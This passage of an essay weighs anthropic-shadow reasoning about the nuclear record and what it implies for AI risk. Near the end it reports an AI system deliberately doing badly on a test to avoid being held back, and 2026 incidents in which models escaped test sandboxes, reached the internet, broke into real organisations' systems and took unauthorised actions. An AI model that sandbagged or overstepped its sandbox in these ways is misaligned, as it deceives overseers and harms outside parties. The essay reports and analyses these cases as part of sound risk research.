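In *The Precipice*, Ord says that the anthropic shadow leads to a form of survivorship bias, the error of treating survivors as typical of everyone who faced a danger. Thomas illustrates this bias with a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. The fact that none of them died of a heart attack before 100 is little evidence that the diet is healthy, because the researcher could have found some centenarians even if it were unhealthy. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would have been good evidence for the diet. Humanity's case is like the search for centenarians only if there were bound to be survivors somewhere.

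### What the answer turns on

Thomas's argument depends on what people can infer from the fact that they exist, which is disputed. There are two common rules for making this inference. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from the actual observers in a chosen group, called the reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

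Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on Shlegeris's post, worked out an example with invented numbers. In it, there is a 50% chance that humans are relatively competent. If they are, there is a 10% chance that nuclear weapons kill everyone, a 20% chance that they leave 5% of people alive, and a 70% chance that they kill nobody. If humans are less competent, there is a 70% chance that everyone dies and a 10% chance that nobody does, while the chance that 5% survive is still 20%. Finnveden supposes that many worlds exist, so that each outcome happens somewhere, and takes the reference class to be people alive in the current year.

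Under SSA, the update depends on the share of living people who are in undamaged worlds. That share is 70 out of 71 if humans are competent and 10 out of 11 if they are less competent, because the worlds where only 5% survive contain so few people. The two shares are close, so belief in competence rises only from 50% to about 52%. Under SIA, the update depends on the number of people in undamaged worlds, which is seven times as large if humans are competent. Belief in competence then rises to 87.5%, the same as under ordinary Bayesian updating with no special rule about observers.

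The 52% figure depends heavily on the reference class. If the class includes everyone who has ever lived, SSA gives nearly the same answer as SIA, because most of its members lived before nuclear weapons and exist on either hypothesis. Finnveden sees no good reason to choose the narrower class and takes this arbitrariness as a reason to distrust SSA itself.

Jessica Taylor argues in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow too* that SSA doesn't support the shadow even without that change. Taylor imagines a universe with a single inhabited world, where a cold war is equally likely to have a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction. If humanity survives, as many people live after the cold war as before it. Under SSA, a universe is picked according to its probability, and then a person is picked from it. Someone who finds that the cold war is over can rule out every universe where it killed everyone.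 The remaining universes have equal populations, so their relative probabilities don't change. The odds are therefore 90 to one (90% against 1%) for the safer possibility, as they are under SIA. With a single world, SSA also gives 87.5% in Finnveden's example.

A commenter on Taylor's post replied that the shadow returns if there are many planets and the reference class contains only people who live after the invention of nuclear weapons. SSA then gives no reason to favour the safer possibility. Taylor accepted this but called that reference class an odd choice. With 100 planets and a reference class that also includes people from before the cold war, SSA still favours the safer possibility by about 48 to one. A strong shadow therefore needs both many planets and a narrow reference class.

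Neither rule is easy to accept in full. If one theory of the universe predicts a trillion times as many observers as another, SIA favours it by a trillion to one before anyone has done an experiment. SSA leads to the doomsday argument, which concludes that humanity will probably die out fairly soon, because otherwise people alive today would be unusually early among all the humans who ever live. Thomas prefers not to rest the case on either rule. Thomas's view is that in ordinary situations people should match their beliefs to the known chances, and that it would be strange if their reasoning about a coin depended on how many people would exist after heads. This is reasonable, though Thomas acknowledges that other philosophers dispute it.

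### Turchin's defence of the shadow

Alexey Turchin, who is mainly worried about runaway global warming, thinks that the shadow survives these objections in a weaker form. He accepts that SIA counts strongly against extreme versions, such as a universe where empty space collapses every 10,000 years. But some dangers may be present on every habitable planet. Comets may have brought water to Earth, and an asteroid probably cleared the way for mammals by killing the dinosaurs, so there may be no safer planets where observers could have found themselves. This argument applies more to asteroids than to nuclear weapons, because observers can evolve without nuclear weapons.

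Turchin also points out that dangerous planets may be more common. If 10,000 planets each have a 1% chance of surviving and ten others are certain to survive, about 100 dangerous planets and all ten safe ones will still have people on them, so an observer is more likely to be on a dangerous planet. But dangerous planets outnumber safe ones by 1,000 to one at the start, and survival cuts that ratio to ten to one. Survival is still strong evidence of safety, and dangerous planets remain the majority only because the example starts with so many of them.

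For nuclear war, the most important part of Turchin's defence is its definition of an observer. Turchin would include only "qualified observers", people able to think about problems like the anthropic shadow, who have existed in significant numbers for about 50 years. Because a nuclear war would hit the large university cities, Turchin suggests treating it as the extinction of such observers even if billions of other people survived. This definition is close to the narrow reference class that Taylor finds odd. It also seems too strict, because a surviving farmer in New Zealand would know that there had been a nuclear war.

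Even on this definition, Turchin thinks the quiet record is some evidence, and that it supports a typical wait of about 100 years before a nuclear war better than a wait of ten or 1,000 years. If the typical wait were ten years, qualified observers would be unlikely to find themselves this late in the nuclear age. If it were 1,000 years, they would be surprisingly early, but this is the doomsday argument again and is open to the same doubts.

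Another commenter on Shlegeris's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, suggested a different reason why observers might rarely find a nuclear war in their past, even if people could survive one. Perhaps most people who see a world like this one live in computer simulations, and nobody simulates a world after a nuclear war. But he tentatively concluded that people should still act as if nuclear war were unlikely. He reasoned that their choices matter most if they aren't in a simulation, and that most unsimulated people with this history live in worlds where nuclear war is rare.

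### How much it could matter for nuclear war

Even if Thomas, Armstrong and Taylor are all wrong and the overconfidence factor is a fair correction, it would be small for nuclear war, which would probably leave many survivors. If *Q* is 0.9, meaning a nuclear war has a one in ten chance of killing everyone, and *P* is 0.5, the factor is 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06. The factor can never be more than 1/*Q*, so the true chance of war could be at most 11% higher than an estimate based on the record.

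This factor counts only extinction, but a war that killed most people would also leave fewer observers. In *Anthropic Arguments and MAD*, a 2013 post about mutual deterrence, Jeff Kaufman estimates that people oversample the outcome without a nuclear war by roughly the ratio of today's population to the population after one. If a war between the United States and Russia killed five of today's eight billion people, that ratio would be eight to three, or about 2.7. For a war decades ago it could be lower, because the population would have had time to recover.

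The effect on the argument can be calculated with the two earlier hypotheses, which put the yearly chance of nuclear war at 0.1% and 2% and are equally likely at the start. The table assumes SSA, many worlds and a reference class of people alive now, which are the assumptions most favourable to the shadow.

| Observers left after a nuclear war, compared with today | Probability of the safer hypothesis after 81 quiet years |
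|---|---|
| 100% (no shadow) | 83% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 37.5% (three of eight billion) | 71% |
| 10% | 58% |
| None | 50% |

The years without nuclear war would be worthless as evidence only if a war would have left no observers. A war that killed five billion people would make them considerably weaker evidence, but the safer hypothesis would still be much better supported. The result also depends heavily on who counts as an observer. Someone who counts only Turchin's qualified observers might use the 10% row even for a war that most people survived.

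Others who have considered nuclear war also expect a modest effect. Shlegeris replied to Harth that a nuclear war could well have left survivors, so the absence of a war is still evidence against the views of people who expected one. Finnveden reports that Anders Sandberg, who helped develop the original argument about the shadow, said in a podcast interview that selection effects change the estimated risk of nuclear war by less than a factor of two. Sandberg's calculation uses near-miss statistics, and Finnveden didn't know of a written version.

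Ord takes a similar view elsewhere in *The Precipice*, writing that selection effects don't seem to have distorted the historical record much. He adds that only a handful of papers address the topic and that some methodological problems are unresolved. This is compatible with his remark about survivorship bias, since the bias could exist but be small.

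## What the nuclear record can say about AI

Ord's estimate of the risk from AI depends little on what has happened since 1945. In *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 6 from all causes. In a podcast episode by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he split the AI figure into a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that, if they do, they will lose control of their future.

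Ord's nuclear figure is low partly because he knows of no way for a war with current arsenals to kill everyone, so these figures don't show that humanity handles nuclear weapons a hundred times better than it will handle AI. His nuclear figure is compatible with a high chance of war. Laplace's rule puts the chance of at least one nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 55%, and if one such war in 550 ended in existential catastrophe, the risk would still be 1 in 1,000.

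### Why 81 years reassure so little

Ord uses humanity's long survival to estimate the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids. If that risk were 1% a century, the chance of lasting 2,000 centuries would be about two in a billion, so the true risk must be far lower.

The record is much too short to support this argument for anthropogenic risk. At a risk of 1 in 6 per century, the probability of surviving 81 years is 0.86, and even at 50% per century it is 0.57. Someone who initially thought 1 in 6 and 1 in 1,000 equally likely would be only 54% confident in the lower figure after 81 years of survival. And most of Ord's 1 in 6 comes from AI and engineered pandemics, which were hardly dangers for most of those years.

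Ord finds some comfort in history. Wiblin told him that his own picture of the world would lead him to expect many more disasters that kill millions of people than have occurred. Ord agreed that their rarity is some evidence that people seldom want to do terrible things, or that others often stop them. But he warned that you can infer very little from this once a hundred times as many people have the means.

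Vasco, a commenter on Ord's 2024 talk, put the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at about six in a trillion, and defended such low figures by fitting a curve to the death tolls of conflicts since 1400. Another commenter, Linch, objected that there have been only about four billion species, so even a perfect record across all of them couldn't support a figure much below one in a billion. Vasco replied that human history is short too, yet nobody thinks there is a one in a million chance of a person growing as tall as the distance to the Sun. But the causes of human height are stable, while the means of killing people changed abruptly in 1945 and may be changing again.

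### What Ord has said since 2020

In the 2024 talk, Ord said that none of his estimates had moved far. He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was about to expire. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear risk, had also left the field. He thought language models had lowered the risk from AI, because they had been trained on a vast amount of writing about human values and were not inherently agents, meaning systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. But the largest companies on Earth were now racing one another to develop AI, which raised the risk.

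In the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (November 2025), Ord said that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, had made language models behave more like agents again. This reversed part of the good news. *The Precipice* had called the case for existential risk from AI the most speculative of the major ones. Ord now thought it "certainly less speculative", though he added that some bright people in the field still consider it overblown.

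In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in July, he gave 2038 as his median date for AI capable of taking over the world. If he still thought there was a 20% chance of losing control of it, a 50% chance of such AI by 2038 would give a 10% risk by that year, before counting the rest of the century.

Ord also draws a lesson about verification from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their bomber fleets, but each needed proof that the other was doing so. Someone eventually thought of sawing the aircraft in half on the runway, where spy planes could see the pieces. Ord thinks most people who dismiss a verifiable agreement on AI have spent less than a day on the problem. His lesson relies only on the fact that rivals who distrusted each other found a way to check, so it holds however likely nuclear war was.

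### Carrying the update over to AI

The nuclear record can change an estimate of AI risk only through something that affects both nuclear risk and AI risk, such as general competence with dangerous technology. Suppose the risk from AI is 5% if humans are competent and 40% if they aren't. Someone who gives competence a 50% chance should put the risk at 22.5%. In Finnveden's invented example, the absence of nuclear war raised belief in competence to 87.5% under ordinary updating, but only to 52% under SSA with a narrow reference class. The table shows the resulting estimates of AI risk, both for these figures and for a case where competence matters less, with a risk of 15% if humans are competent and 30% if they aren't.

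| Belief in competence | AI risk, if 5% with competence and 40% without | AI risk, if 15% with competence and 30% without |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| 52% | 21.8% | 22.2% |
| 87.5% | 9.4% | 16.9% |

The same update more than halves the estimated risk in one case and cuts it by a quarter in the other. So people who agree completely about the nuclear record from 1945 to 2026 can still disagree about the risk from AI, because they disagree about how much general competence would help.

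When Shlegeris wrote *How good is humanity at coordination?* in 2020, optimists tended to put the existential risk from AI at 1–10%, and people in his own camp at 40–80%. Judging by Rohin Shah's estimates, the nuclear record seems to explain only part of that gap. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah guessed there was a roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future. In 2020 he told Shlegeris that he might put the risk at 30% if he came to think coordination was hard and the lack of accidents was just luck. That is triple his earlier estimate but still below the range of Shlegeris's camp.

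Shah didn't want anyone to rely on the figure. Bergal, one of the interviewers, wrote a post about the interview, and Shah said in the comments that he might have answered 80% or 95% at another time of day. He also calculated that he and Ord disagreed by a factor of about four, which he considered small given the uncertainty.

Estimates still differ widely. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, says that some circles wouldn't consider a 30% chance within five years extreme, but he is very unsure of his own estimate. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, is suspicious of such estimates. He quotes a figure of over 10% from Evan Hubinger, a safety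 researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and suggests that people who can't keep all the considerations in their heads just make up a number.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Shah himself thinks nuclear weapons are a poor comparison for AI accidents. An AI that escaped control and killed everyone would kill its makers too, so nobody gains by threatening to build one, and everyone should want to avoid the accident. In this respect AI looks safer than nuclear weapons.

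Mutual deterrence, rather than general competence, may have prevented nuclear war. If so, the absence of nuclear war is evidence for a safeguard that AI lacks. Suppose three possibilities are equally likely: people are competent in general, only deterrence restrains them, or neither is true. The yearly chances of nuclear war below are the two used throughout, and the AI risks are again 5% and 40%.

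| Possibility | Yearly chance of nuclear war | AI risk | Probability at the start | Probability after 81 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General competence | 0.1% | 5% | 33% | 45% |
| Deterrence only | 0.1% | 40% | 33% | 45% |
| Neither | 2% | 40% | 33% | 10% |

The years without nuclear war make it unlikely that nothing was preventing one. But they lower the estimate of the overall risk from AI only from 28% to 24%, because deterrence explains them exactly as well as competence does.

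Shah's claim that everyone should want to avoid an AI accident also has a weakness. A commenter on Bergal's post pointed out that even China and India would each bear less than half of the deaths in an extinction, and most countries less than 1%. A government or company that thinks only of itself will therefore take more risk than it should. Shah agreed and said this was why he works on AI safety. Racing could increase the risk further if each developer would rather risk an accident than lose. A developer whose haste had raised its chance of disaster to 99% would do better to drop out and let a careful rival with a 1% chance finish, but it would have to know both numbers and believe them.

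Ord suggests comparing AI with all nuclear technology, including power stations, because AI has civilian uses that may themselves be dangerous. This comparison suits Shah's interest in accidents, since nobody gains from a meltdown and deterrence plays no part in preventing one. It is also less comforting, because reactors at Chernobyl and Fukushima failed. Those failures count against human competence, but they didn't come close to killing everyone, which fits Shah's idea that something stops the very worst outcomes.

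Governments built the nuclear arsenals, while private companies are building the most advanced AI. Ord worries that commercial racing will make it harder for companies to stop when a system looks too dangerous, and he notes that a country can do little about a company based elsewhere. Shah puts more trust in the shareholders, laws and colleagues that constrain a company's leaders. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that stopping the race is as hard as people assume, and notes that some of those running it say AI poses a huge and imminent risk. Unlike the Soviet and American leaders of the 1950s, who had to deal with an enemy, some of today's developers already agree with their rivals about the danger.

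A more serious difference is that a warhead does nothing until someone launches it. The satellite warning Petrov received was an error, not an attempt to deceive him. Ord describes tests in which an AI system learned that it wouldn't be deployed if it did too well at a certain task, and then deliberately did badly. Safeguards that worked against faulty equipment and frightened officers may not work against a system that can look for ways around them.

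Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), mainly stress that humanity would not get a second try with AI. After the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line because slow messages had nearly kept their leaders from resolving it. Even a nuclear war would probably have left survivors who could learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their methods only on AI too weak to take over, and that those methods must then work the first time on AI strong enough to do so.

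The nuclear age did have one gamble of this kind. Before the first test in July 1945, some of the scientists feared that it might set off a reaction that would burn the oceans and kill all life on land. They thought this unlikely but worried that their calculations had missed something, and as far as anyone knows, they never told the president. Nothing happened because the reaction was physically impossible, so the outcome is no evidence that people handle such gambles well.

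Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, leaving time to correct mistakes. Governments have tried to control nuclear weapons by confining them to a few hands. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose doing the same with advanced AI because the knowledge is already widespread and the attempt would create single points of failure. If they are right, the nuclear record is weak evidence about AI, and the history of ordinary industrial safety is more useful. But slow adoption protects people only from harm that systems do after release, and the most worrying incidents of 2026 happened during development and testing.

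### Failed predictions and the urn

Optimists can also argue that people have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. The post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* replies to Ryan Briggs's version of this argument. It suggests that scientists may be better at such forecasts than preachers, and that there are specific reasons to fear AI, but its main argument is the anthropic shadow. A commenter objected with a coin-tossing example much like Thomas's, and the author couldn't explain why extinction should be different.

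Briggs replied that his main point was the resemblance between warnings about AI and prophecies of a messiah, which he called "at minimum an exceptional coincidence". The resemblance might help explain why some people believe the warnings, but it isn't evidence about what an AI system will do. Briggs liked another reader's suggestion that the risk may be real but so strange that people describe it using stories they already know.

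Predictions of nuclear war are a better test than predictions of extinction, because most people would probably have survived a nuclear war and seen the predictions confirmed. Those who thought such a war nearly certain were wrong. This is a reason to discount equally confident claims about AI, but a weak one, because a forecaster can be too pessimistic about nuclear war and still be right about AI.

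Warnings about nuclear war may also have helped to prevent it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the people who feared nuclear war weren't foolish. Leaders on both sides understood that they would lose everything, and many people worked hard to prevent it. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as grounds for hope that governments can avoid a disaster from AI if they take it seriously. If worry helped to prevent nuclear war, it would be odd to cite the same history as a reason to worry less about AI.

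The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that success with one technology carries over to the next. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are technologies with mixed effects, and black balls are technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

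Nick Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Building a nuclear bomb takes plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb by heating sand in a microwave oven. Nobody in 1930 knew that this was impossible, and human skill did not make it so. The good record since 1945 is therefore partly due to how hard bomb material is to make, which has no bearing on how hard AI is to control. The urn comparison can mislead, though, because people can study AI directly and don't have to guess how dangerous it is from earlier technologies.

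### The AI incidents of 2026

AI has now had incidents that resemble nuclear near-misses. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models reached the internet during security tests and broke into the systems of three real organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the search covered 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth case. Anthropic widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more cases.

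In its September assessment of the four cases, Anthropic says the testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The company still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that a misconfiguration doesn't explain. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given a Claude model internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

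OpenAI reacted by slowing down. Its report *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says that in August it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its test environments, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Despite these measures, a research model later gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, says the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

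Someone who thinks competence has prevented nuclear war would find the AI companies' conduct encouraging. The companies published their failures within weeks or months, whereas the Soviet commanders suppressed the story of B-59 for almost 40 years. OpenAI accepted a delay to make its systems safer, even though it was racing other companies. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that when one of OpenAI's new alarms goes off, staff must pause the training or test unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Believing a false alarm would waste some computing time, whereas believing the one Petrov received in 1983 could have contributed to a nuclear war.

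Someone who credits luck would point out that Anthropic found its cases only when it looked back after a rival's disclosure, and that OpenAI's August improvements didn't prevent the September incident. The damage was limited, perhaps because the models were given narrow test tasks and weren't yet capable of doing more harm.

The sequence of events favours the second reading for the safeguards, which were weaker than the companies believed. Sagan found the same problem in the American nuclear archives. But none of these incidents came close to killing everyone, and they don't show how a more capable system would behave. They are useful as evidence because they are small and frequent enough to study, and because they leave plenty of observers, so the anthropic shadow doesn't affect them. They are also better documented than the Soviet false alarm. METR, the non-profit evaluator investigating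 the Claude incidents, has access to the transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information.
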